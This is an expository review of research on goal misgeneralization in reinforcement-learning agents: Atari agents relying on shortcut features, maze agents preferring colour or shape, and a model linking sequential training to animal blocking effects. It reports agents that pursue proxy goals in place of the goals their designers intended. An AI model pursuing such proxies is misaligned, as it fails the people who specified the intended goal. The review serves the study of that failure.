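Delfosse and colleagues then trained agents with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent, so the ball provides enough information. They also trained other agents with an added reward based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. These did not rely on the opponent, even though they could still see it.

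Hiding the opponent also produces screens the agent has never seen, and their unfamiliarity alone might disrupt its play. A better test keeps everything visible but stops the opponent from following the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this by overwriting the game's memory to hold the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. If anything, this should make the game easier.

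| Training method | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six methods produced agents that lost badly, but the IMPALA agents hardly changed. The reward and the correlation in the game are therefore not enough to make an agent depend on the opponent's paddle, and something in the training method or the network must matter too. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA's training that might be responsible, but they did not test them separately. The IMPALA agents were also weaker than most of the others in the normal game.

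The altered game shows that most of these agents use the opponent's position, but it doesn't quite show what goal they pursue. An agent that scores about −15 could be skilfully keeping its paddle level with the motionless opponent, which would be goal misgeneralization, or moving it aimlessly, which would be a capability failure. Recording the height of the agent's paddle would distinguish the two.

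### Simpler versions of other games

The change to Pong was one of about 30 that Blüml and colleagues made across 17 games. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so that a harder task couldn't explain a lower score. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results.

| Change to the game | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after |
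|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The researchers also tested more than 120 people on 15 games, with one change to each. People did much better on 11 of the altered games and somewhat better on two others. They did worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Everyone played the normal game first, so practice probably explains some of the improvement, but it can't explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

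Blüml and colleagues interpret the collapses as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts, but some of the changes support this better than others. The PPO agents see Breakout in greyscale, and a red ball may have a brightness that their networks can't detect. They would then fail even if they had learned to track the ball and nothing else. Agents that received a list of objects were largely unaffected by colour changes, which fits this explanation, though most of them still did badly when the researchers changed how a game worked. The motionless opponent in Pong is more informative because it separates two features that the agent can still see.

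In Pong, saliency maps marked the ball and paddles, which gave the wrong impression of what the agent relied on. Blüml and colleagues argue from this that only altering the game can show that an agent relies on a shortcut. The hint pixels are an exception, but the researchers had planted that shortcut themselves and knew where it was.

Of the Atari games, Kangaroo comes closest to testing what an agent seeks. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points. Their agents mostly stayed on the bottom floor and punched. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents that used decision trees completed the level. The normal game's reward favoured punching over the intended goal of reaching the joey, so the punching is not goal misgeneralization.

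Removing the monkeys takes away a danger but also a main source of points, so some drop in the score was inevitable. But the agents could still have earned points by collecting fruit or reaching the joey, and they typically scored nothing. They may have learned to seek monkeys in particular, or they may have been unable to play on a screen without them. Both explanations fit the scores. A level with a monkey in one direction and the joey in the other would show which one the agent goes to.

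## Colour against shape in the choice of a target

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The test mazes had no yellow line. Instead, each contained a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape, both placed at random. The mouse went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. In an earlier version with different objects, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

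The proxy was a direction in CoinRun and a place in the cheese maze. Here the target moved during training, so no part of the maze was more strongly associated with reward than any other. The two features that always occurred together, yellow colour and line shape, were both properties of the target itself.

Unlike the earlier tests, this one has no right answer. A CoinRun level with a moved coin still contains a coin, so an agent that runs past it has missed what the designers rewarded. A maze with a yellow gem and a red line contains nothing that ever earned a reward. A mouse that takes the gem has misgeneralized if the designers wanted lines, but has chosen correctly if they wanted yellow things. If they wanted only yellow lines, neither object will do. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The test shows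 which feature guides the mouse whatever the designers intended.

### Objects that vanish

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain the preference and first found a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each square in the largest mazes 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. Objects that remained visible were 1 to 4 coloured pixels. The red line also had a few yellow pixels at full size, and the gem and the original line were slightly different yellows.

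Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak because the agent couldn't see the red line half the time. A rough calculation suggests that the result still holds. The calculation assumes that the two objects vanish independently, that a mouse that sees only one object goes to it, and that a mouse that sees neither finds each first half the time. A mouse with no preference would then take the gem in about 65 per cent of mazes, and a mouse that always preferred the gem would take it in about 85 per cent. The measured 89 per cent is close to the second figure.

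The shrinking changes how the preference can be interpreted, though. A diagonal line and a gem hardly differ in shape when each is two pixels in size, so in large mazes colour was almost the only feature left for the agent to use.

### A smaller maze and many more agents

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the game. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, so both shapes stayed visible. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue values either 0 or 255. They removed dead ends so that the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

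Each agent had two scores. Its preference was the share of test mazes in which it reached a given object first, and its capability was the average number of steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object along the way about 20 per cent of the time, so a score of 80 per cent counts as a full preference. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, the forum version of the study, reports that the first agent trained took the yellow gem 81 per cent of the time. Poor resolution was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

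They then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several competent ones had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went to it instead, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, and some became much less competent.

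A general preference for colour over shape doesn't predict this pattern, because an agent that wanted yellow things should have rejected both the red line and the green line.

### Yellow as red plus green

The agent receives its picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow appears as high values at the same place in both the red and green grids.

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
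|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

Suppose the background is black, which is 0 in all three grids, and the network has learned to find its target from the green values alone. This works perfectly in training. In the test, the yellow gem has a green value of 255 and the red line has a green value of 0, the same as the background. The mouse goes to the gem because the gem is the only object the network can detect.

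Both objects have a red value of 255, so a network that uses only the red channel cannot distinguish them by colour. Its choice has to depend on something else, such as shape or distance.

Replacing the red line with a green one swaps the roles of the two detectors. The red detector now finds only the gem. The green detector finds both objects, and an agent that uses it will choose the line if it has also learned something about shape. That agent would therefore appear to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, even though it uses the green values in the same way in both.

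Such an agent can't tell yellow from green, so it has learned much less than a concept of colour. Every training maze held only one target, so the mouse had to distinguish yellow from the background, the walls and itself, but never from another object of a different colour. A detector that reads a single grid can do that.

The blue line also fits this account. A yellow line is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue grid, and a blue line is the reverse, so a detector trained on yellow in any single grid should not recognize it. The account does not explain why the results for the red and green lines differ, because red and green are equivalent in the table. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to the game's nine background textures, which are not spread evenly over the three grids and so may make the target easier to find in one grid than in another. When they trained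 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines became much more similar.

#### How well the explanation holds

If the choice of grid explains the preference, the same agents should prefer a green line to a red one and the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker fit than the researchers had expected.

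This is good evidence that the grid matters, but the two tests are not independent. Both contain the red line, so anything that made an agent worse at reaching red lines would raise both scores. The study also infers which grid each agent used from the agent's choices, without examining the networks. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) did examine the networks of two image classifiers, and found that the first-layer filters looked identical for red, green and blue in the one trained on shape but differed in the one trained on colour. The same comparison on the maze agents would show whether the ones that ignore red lines give little weight to the red values.

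Testing each object alone would also help, because a mouse that reads only green and a mouse that detects both objects but prefers yellow make the same choice when both are present. If the maze has a black background and contains only a red line, the first mouse should wander, because it would detect nothing there, while the second should go straight to the line. The wandering might be fairly efficient, since a few of the agents found invisible objects in about 38 steps on average.

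Some agents don't fit the single-grid account. One, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek call Agent-8894 after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have learned both colour and shape and given shape more weight.

A larger exception came from 100 agents trained on a red line against black. A red line appears in only one grid, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and the rest pursued the gem. The researchers do not explain this split, but another result suggests a possible reason. When these agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, they took the red line more than 80 per cent of the time, more often than a full preference should produce. They may have been steering around the other line as if it were a wall. A yellow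 line contains green, so agents that avoid green might avoid it too and take the gem. If so, the green values affected the choice of target even though they had never helped the agents find one.

### Image classifiers that prefer shape

Researchers have asked the same question about networks trained to label pictures, and the answer has depended on the pictures. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a method from research on how children learn words. They tested whether a network matched a picture of an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. The network matched by shape 68 per cent of the time on one set of pictures and 97 per cent on another.

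Other studies used artificial pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on such pictures and then tested how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the networks' activations. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture when those were the two predictive features. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured the networks' answers instead. On pictures of simple symbols, three kinds of network labelled almost entirely by colour, and repeating the training from 10 different starting points made little difference.

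These results are compatible because the training data differ. Cars in photographs come in many colours, so colour is a poor guide to the label and a network has to learn about shape. In the artificial pictures, as in the maze, colour was a perfect guide.

Together, the studies offer some support for the narrower claim that colour tends to win over shape when the two predict equally well and the network starts from random parameters. They also measure a feature's simplicity separately from what a network later learns, so explaining the network's preferences by simplicity is no longer circular. Hermann and Lampinen measured how easily each feature could be read from an untrained network. Colour was easiest, then shape, then texture, and the trained networks preferred them in the same order. Scimeca and colleagues estimated the length of the description each feature needs, and the networks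 preferred features with shorter descriptions.

Even the narrower claim isn't enough to predict what a maze agent will do. Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers had to tell several colours apart to give the right label, whereas the maze agents only had to detect one. Many of these agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, and in later maze experiments shape mattered more than colour.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that ImageNet networks favour texture over shape, after testing them on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also covered the background, which gave it an advantage. They also argue that forcing a network to choose between two cues can show which is more conspicuous without showing which it normally relies on.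 The original comparison of gem and line is open to the same objection, because the gem was visible much more often.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and recorded how much of its accuracy a network kept. A standard network kept 80 per cent when they smoothed the texture, 92 per cent when they converted the pictures to greyscale, and 28 per cent when they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The percentages are not directly comparable because the alterations were not equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

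Comparing kinds of picture avoids much of this difficulty, because it applies the same alterations to each. With the same network design, removing colour harmed performance most on medical images, while removing texture harmed it most on aerial and satellite images. Training methods also matter, as a network of the same design trained by a more modern procedure kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures could differ greatly on negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours.

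### One agent and many seeds

Langosco and colleagues ran 102 trials with a trained agent. If the trials are independent, the agent's rate of choosing the yellow gem is estimated at between about 82 and 94 per cent. One such agent is enough to show that rewarding an agent for reaching yellow lines can produce one that prefers yellow gems to red lines. Measuring how often training produces such agents requires repeating the training, because more trials with the same agent would only measure that agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, but do not give a rate for each.

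The forum version describes two fully competent agents from the same training procedure. Agent-3016 preferred the green line, while Agent-3472 preferred the yellow gem. Anyone who had trained only one of them could have accurately reported that agent's preference, for shape in the first case or colour in the second, without learning that the same procedure can produce the other.

Image classifiers vary in a similar way. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of one network from different seeds. On the first set of pictures, the copies chose the shape match 63 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, although their accuracy at labelling photographs was almost identical. The preference also fluctuated during a single training run.

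To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour grids, which gives the network more ways to find it. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects. One agent did worse than random play when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but pursued purple lines keenly. Another was competent on every pair and had no colour preference. Agent-439 was the only competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The gem matched the training target's colour exactly, while the line matched its shape but matched its colour in only two of the three grids. A strong preference for colour over shape was therefore the exception among competent agents.

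Each agent played 1,000 mazes per pair, so luck in the test mazes can't explain a strong preference. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and a search that wide is likely to find an agent that is unique in some respect. Smaller studies would usually miss behaviour this rare. If 1 agent in 500 has it, a study of 100 agents has an 82 per cent chance of including none.

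In these experiments, the seed set both the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained on, so the variation between agents could come from either. To measure how much each contributes, one could train some agents from the same starting parameters on different mazes, and others from different starting parameters on the same mazes.

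## Agents trained on one goal and then another

The agents that chose between a gem and a line had one kind of target throughout their training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave many of their agents a second target after the agents had learned the first. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects, most of which had never earned a reward. They wanted to use an agent's training history alone to predict what it would pursue, partly because language models also go through several stages of training.

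The agent moves through a maze of 8 by 8 squares. A program turns each square into a wall with probability 0.2 and discards any maze with open squares that the agent can't reach. The agent sees the whole maze as a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and has at most 200 steps. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible objects.

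Each training stage lasted 3 million steps of PPO, with the same goal object in every maze. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red and black objects. They left out blue as a second goal because red and blue each correspond to one colour grid in the agent's picture, so the results should mirror each other. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 for the main analysis. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze (a second object that had no effect on reward), for a total of 298.

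For the tests, the researchers added a colour (green) and two shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond) that had never served as goals. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### One score for each object

An agent trained without distractors has encountered only one object at a time, so its reward never depended on choosing between two. Its choices in the test could therefore have been inconsistent. For example, it might have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses.

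Brown and Young therefore checked whether a single number per object could account for an agent's choices. They used the Elo system, which rates chess players from the results of their games. Apart from a change of scale, it assumes that

$$P(A \text{ before } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two objects. This is a demanding assumption. If an agent takes A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, it must take A over C at odds of 9 to 1. Reaching neither object counts as one more competitor, with its score fixed at zero, so an object with a negative score is one that the agent usually ignores.

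The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the remaining quarter, then repeated this for the other quarters. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs (standard error 0.18 percentage points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 89.73 per cent figure excludes pairs where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

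So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects that they had never had to compare in training. A network that responds to each object with a certain strength and steers towards the stronger response would produce the same kind of scores without weighing one object against another. The scores summarize the agent's behaviour and don't show what happens inside the network.

### What the first stage leaves behind

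Brown and Young scored a feature such as "red" by averaging an agent's scores over all the test objects that had it. Among agents with one stage of training, shape usually outweighed colour. For example, the agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An exception was the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, the cross was the most influential feature and black was the least. The walls were also black, and agents trained on black goals learned to pursue the shape.

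Agents trained on one goal and then another kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses pursued crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained on red crosses alone. To check this across all the two-stage agents, the researchers compared agents whose histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. The agents that had trained on the feature valued it much more, even though it played no part in their second goal. The first stage therefore has a lasting effect, but this comparison doesn't measure how much of that effect the second stage removed.

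When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. For example, training an agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses increased its preference for red in the second stage, but its preference for crosses stayed far below that of the agent trained only on red crosses. When goals shared a feature, the preference for a goal's other feature was often much lower if that goal came second than if it came first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing the stages made no strong difference.

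The training curves suggest why a shared feature has this effect. When an agent's goal changed, its reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. Sometimes the reward did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Such an agent collects its reward from the start, so PPO's updates soon become small and the agent learns little about the new feature.

Brown and Young note that the result also resembles loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to get worse at learning new things as training goes on. But a general loss of plasticity should hold back a new feature whether or not the goals overlap. New features gained much less when the goals overlapped than when they didn't, so the overlap itself must matter.

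Each agent was trained from a single random seed, a more serious weakness here than in most of the earlier experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found competent agents with opposite preferences that differed only in their seed. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but the single-stage average for crosses includes only three networks and the one for red only four. The comparison between the red-cross and red-diamond agents uses one network for each. The 96 two-stage agents all began as copies of the same 12 networks, so any peculiarity of the network trained on red crosses could carry over to its eight copies.

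### A model of how values change

Brown and Young propose a model, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a vector $w$ of 10 numbers and simulates how training changes them.

Write an object as a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is

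$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

"Value" here means how strongly the object attracts the agent, which is different from the critic's prediction of reward. The saliency matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. Its diagonal entries control how easily each feature gains value, and its other entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another. If the maze contains one object, the agent reaches it with probability

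$$\Pi=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

and if it contains two, with values $v_a$ and $v_b$, the agent reaches the first with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$. The 1 in each denominator stands for reaching nothing.

Simulated training changes $w$ in small steps that increase $\Pi+\tau h(\Pi)$ for the current goal. The entropy $h(\Pi)$ is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or not, so this term keeps success from becoming certain. The constant $\tau$ sets how much it counts. The direction of each step is

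$$(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi$$

The factor $1-\tau v$ reaches zero when $v=1/\tau$, so training stops there. Until then, $w$ always moves along the same line, in the direction $S^{\mathsf T}\phi$. The points where $\phi\cdot Sw=1/\tau$ form a flat surface, called a hyperplane, at right angles to this line. Training therefore takes $w$ to the nearest point on the hyperplane, which mathematicians call a projection:

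$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi$$

A second stage starts from the result and projects it onto the hyperplane of the second goal. (With a distractor, training also pushes $w$ away from the distractor's features, and this simple formula no longer applies.)

A small example has four features, in the order cross, ring, red and black. Let $S$ be diagonal with entries 2, 2, 1 and 1, so that shapes are more salient than colours. Let $w$ start at zero and let $1/\tau=4$.

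Training on a red cross uses $\phi=(1,0,1,0)$. Then $S^{\mathsf T}\phi=(2,0,1,0)$, whose squared length is 5, and the formula gives $w=\tfrac45(2,0,1,0)=(1.6,0,0.8,0)$. Multiplying by $S$ gives values of 3.2 for the cross shape and 0.8 for red. The cross's entry in $S$ is only twice as large as red's, but the cross gets four times as much value because $S$ affects both how far each number in $w$ moves and how much that number then counts toward the value.

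When the same agent is then trained on a black cross, the object already has a value of 3.2 because it is a cross, so only 0.8 remains to be learned. Four-fifths of that goes to the cross shape and one-fifth to black.

| Value of | Cross | Ring | Red | Black | A red cross | A black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 3.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| After further training on black crosses | 3.84 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 4.64 | 4.00 |

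The agent now values the red cross above the black cross, even though the black cross earned reward most recently. In a maze with both, it would go to the red cross about 65 per cent of the time and to the black cross about 34 per cent. Without the first stage, the black cross would have ended with a value of 0.8 instead of 0.16. If the stages were reversed, the agent would prefer the black cross.

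If the second goal is a black ring instead, it shares no features with the red cross, so it has no value at the start. The ring shape then gains the full 3.2 and the color black gains the full 0.8, and the order of the stages makes no difference. The example therefore reproduces the main patterns in the two-stage agents.

The strength of the effect also depends on how much value the shared feature already has. An agent trained on red rings and then on red crosses would start the second stage with red worth only 0.8. The cross would still reach 2.56, four-fifths of what it would gain without the first stage.

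### The fitted strengths

Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ so that the simulated agents behaved as much like the real ones as possible. The diagonal of $SS^{\mathsf T}$ measures how strongly training on a feature raises that feature's value.

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
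| Circle (tests only) | 2.77 |
| Green (never a goal) | 2.75 |
| Black | 1.59 |
| Hollow diamond (tests only) | 1.45 |

Three of the four trained shapes are stronger than every colour. The diamond is weaker than red and blue, which fits the finding that the agent trained on red diamonds came to prefer red. The last entries are less certain, because no agent had a circle, a hollow diamond or anything green as its goal.

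The other entries of $SS^{\mathsf T}$ describe how training on one feature affects another. The entry for diamond and circle is 1.28, so an agent trained on diamonds is also drawn to circles. The hollow diamond has an entry of 0.73 with the ring but almost exactly zero with the filled diamond, so a hole in the middle may affect these networks more than the outline does. The entry for cross and ring is −1.46, so training an agent on one makes it less drawn to the other.

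In the fitted model, a shared feature also has a large effect. According to the projection formula, an agent trained only on red crosses ends up with a value of 1.63 for the cross shape. If it trains on red diamonds first, the value of the cross reaches only 0.28, while the value of red rises from 0.67 to 1.15 during the later training on red crosses. These figures are not independent evidence for the effect, because the fit used agents with such training histories.

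The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so training in the model stops at a value of 1.43. A simulated agent with one object in its maze would then reach its training goal about 81 per cent of the time.

### Blocking in animal learning

The model was inspired by research on how animals learn what predicts food or pain. The experiment closest to the red-diamond case is by the psychologist Leon Kamin. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. Kamin then added a light to the noise, followed by the same shock. The noise already predicted the shock, so the light added no information, and the rats learned little about it, an effect psychologists call blocking.

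Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this explanation into a rule. In the notation of *How common is a common error term*, the strength $V$ of a cue changes on each trial by

$$\Delta V=\alpha\beta\Big(\lambda-\sum V\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the total strength that the outcome can support. The sum runs over all the cues present, so they share one prediction error. Once the noise alone has a strength of $\lambda$, the error is zero and the light gains no strength.

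The maze model has nearly the same form. If $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_i$, each small step of training changes the value of feature $i$ of the goal in proportion to

$$s_i^2\cdot\tau\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\cdot\left(\frac1\tau-v\right)$$

The factor $s_i^2$ corresponds to $\alpha$, and $1/\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$. The middle factor corresponds to $\beta$, except that it changes during training and is smallest when the agent nearly always or nearly never reaches the goal. This factor affects how fast the agent learns but not where learning ends.

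In the example, black gained a fifth of its usual value, so the blocking was strong but incomplete. Kamin's rats had learned about the noise on its own, so the noise could fully predict the shock. But an object in the maze always has two features that share its value, so the feature that carries over to the next goal starts with only part of that value.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also applies to the agents trained in a single stage. When two cues appear together from the start, animals respond less to each cue than if each had been rewarded separately. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) explains this effect, called overshadowing, by the prediction error that the cues share. The more salient cue gains more of the available associative strength, as the cross did in training on red crosses.

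Blocking rules out a simpler account, in which a feature gains value each time it occurs together with reward. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) finds that such a rule produces exactly no blocking in a simple linear memory, because the new cue gains the same strength whatever the learner knew before. A rule that corrects errors does produce blocking. After training on red diamonds, agents routinely reached a red cross and received a reward, yet crosses gained little value. A feature's gain in value depends on how much of the reward remains unexplained when the feature appears, as one would expect from the advantage in PPO's update.

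The analogy also leads to predictions that the experiments don't test. Gershman describes an experiment in which Rescorla rewarded animals after each of two cues separately, then after both together. The animals' response to each cue became weaker, because the two cues together predicted more reward than the animals received. In the maze example, the red cross has a value of 4.64 after both stages, which is above the 4.0 where training stops. A third stage on red crosses should therefore reduce their value, even though the agent is rewarded for reaching them. In the model this follows from the entropy term, but a real agent that already reaches every red cross might hardly change. Brown and Young trained agents for at most two stages, so their data can't settle this.

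The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't fit some findings in animals, and the maze model may have the same faults. In backward blocking, an animal first gets a reward after two cues together and then after one of them alone, and its response to the other cue weakens. Gershman points out that the rule can't explain this because it leaves the values of absent cues unchanged. In the maze example, red likewise keeps its value of 0.8 throughout the training on black crosses. Scoring the same agents before and after the second stage of training would show whether real networks also leave red's value unchanged.

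Psychologists also disagree about how robust blocking is in animals. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to replicate it. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) attributes the failures to aspects of their method, such as the salience of the cues and the reliance on a single control procedure. The evidence for blocking in maze agents does not depend on how this disagreement is resolved, because it comes from the agents themselves.

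### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler and more complicated versions. The numbers in the table are average KL divergences, which measure how far the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (one object, the other, neither) are from the observed ones. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

| Model | Fitted to all 298 agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
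|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, no cross-effects | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| No cross-effects between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The version that uses only the last stage did much worse than the full model, which confirms that the first stage matters. The version that ignores order did almost as well as the full model. In tests that held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, their results differed by 0.0022, less than the standard error of either.

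One reason is that order can't matter for many of these agents. Of the 108 trained without distractors, 12 had only one training stage, 8 trained on the same object twice, and 48 had two goals with no feature in common. The other 40 had the overlap that produced strong order effects.

The right-hand column is a better test of whether training order matters. The full model and the version that ignores order make the same predictions for one-stage agents, so fitting them to those agents should give the same strengths. Any difference in loss on the two-stage agents then comes from how the models treat order. Ignoring order made the loss 9 per cent higher, so including it improves the predictions, though Brown and Young concede that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

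The full model also picked the agent's preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This falls to 79.03 per cent when the "neither" outcomes are removed and the frequencies of the two objects are rescaled to add up to 1. The rescaled figure is more comparable to the Elo scores' 89.73 per cent, because the Elo scores also predict only the choice between two objects. The Elo scores had the advantage of being fitted to each agent's own choices, while the model based its predictions only on the agents' training histories and used the same 57 numbers for all of them.

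Part of the remaining error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. An additive model's error can't fall below 0.1247, even when each agent has its own feature values fitted directly to its choices. Giving each agent a separate value for every object lowers this limit to 0.0921, so some agents must respond to combinations of features. For example, no sum of feature values can describe an agent that pursues red crosses and blue rings but ignores blue crosses and red rings. Both pairs contain the same four features, so an additive model must give them the same total value.

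The table supports this. Without cross-effects, adding values for pairs of features reduced the loss from 0.1765 to 0.1605. Brown and Young did not try pairs and cross-effects together, because that would have required too many parameters.

### Why shape won in these mazes

Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed its target's colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line, while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. The type of network alone can't explain this difference, because both experiments used convolutional networks. Brown and Young attribute their result to these networks, which earlier studies had found to classify by shape, but the classifiers in those studies had mostly learned from pictures in which shape was the better guide.

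Object size explains part of the difference, because the agent could hardly see shapes in the largest gem mazes. But many agents still chose by colour in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where squares were about 13 pixels wide, not much smaller than the 16 pixels here.

The walls may matter more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that their agents found the target through a single colour grid, in which it stood out from the background. That shortcut may not work with black walls. If the open squares are white, a red cross is as bright as the floor in the red grid, so it can't be seen there, and it is as dark as the walls in the green and blue grids. A network that reads only the green or blue grid can therefore tell the cross from a wall only by its shape. To use colour, it has to compare grids. Comparing grids doesn't help with black objects, which fits the very low strength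 of black in the model.

Brown and Young could test this by training the same agents in mazes with grey walls. A red cross would then be darker than anything else in the green and blue grids, so a network could find it without learning its shape. If the agents preferred shape because of the walls, that preference should be much weaker after this training.

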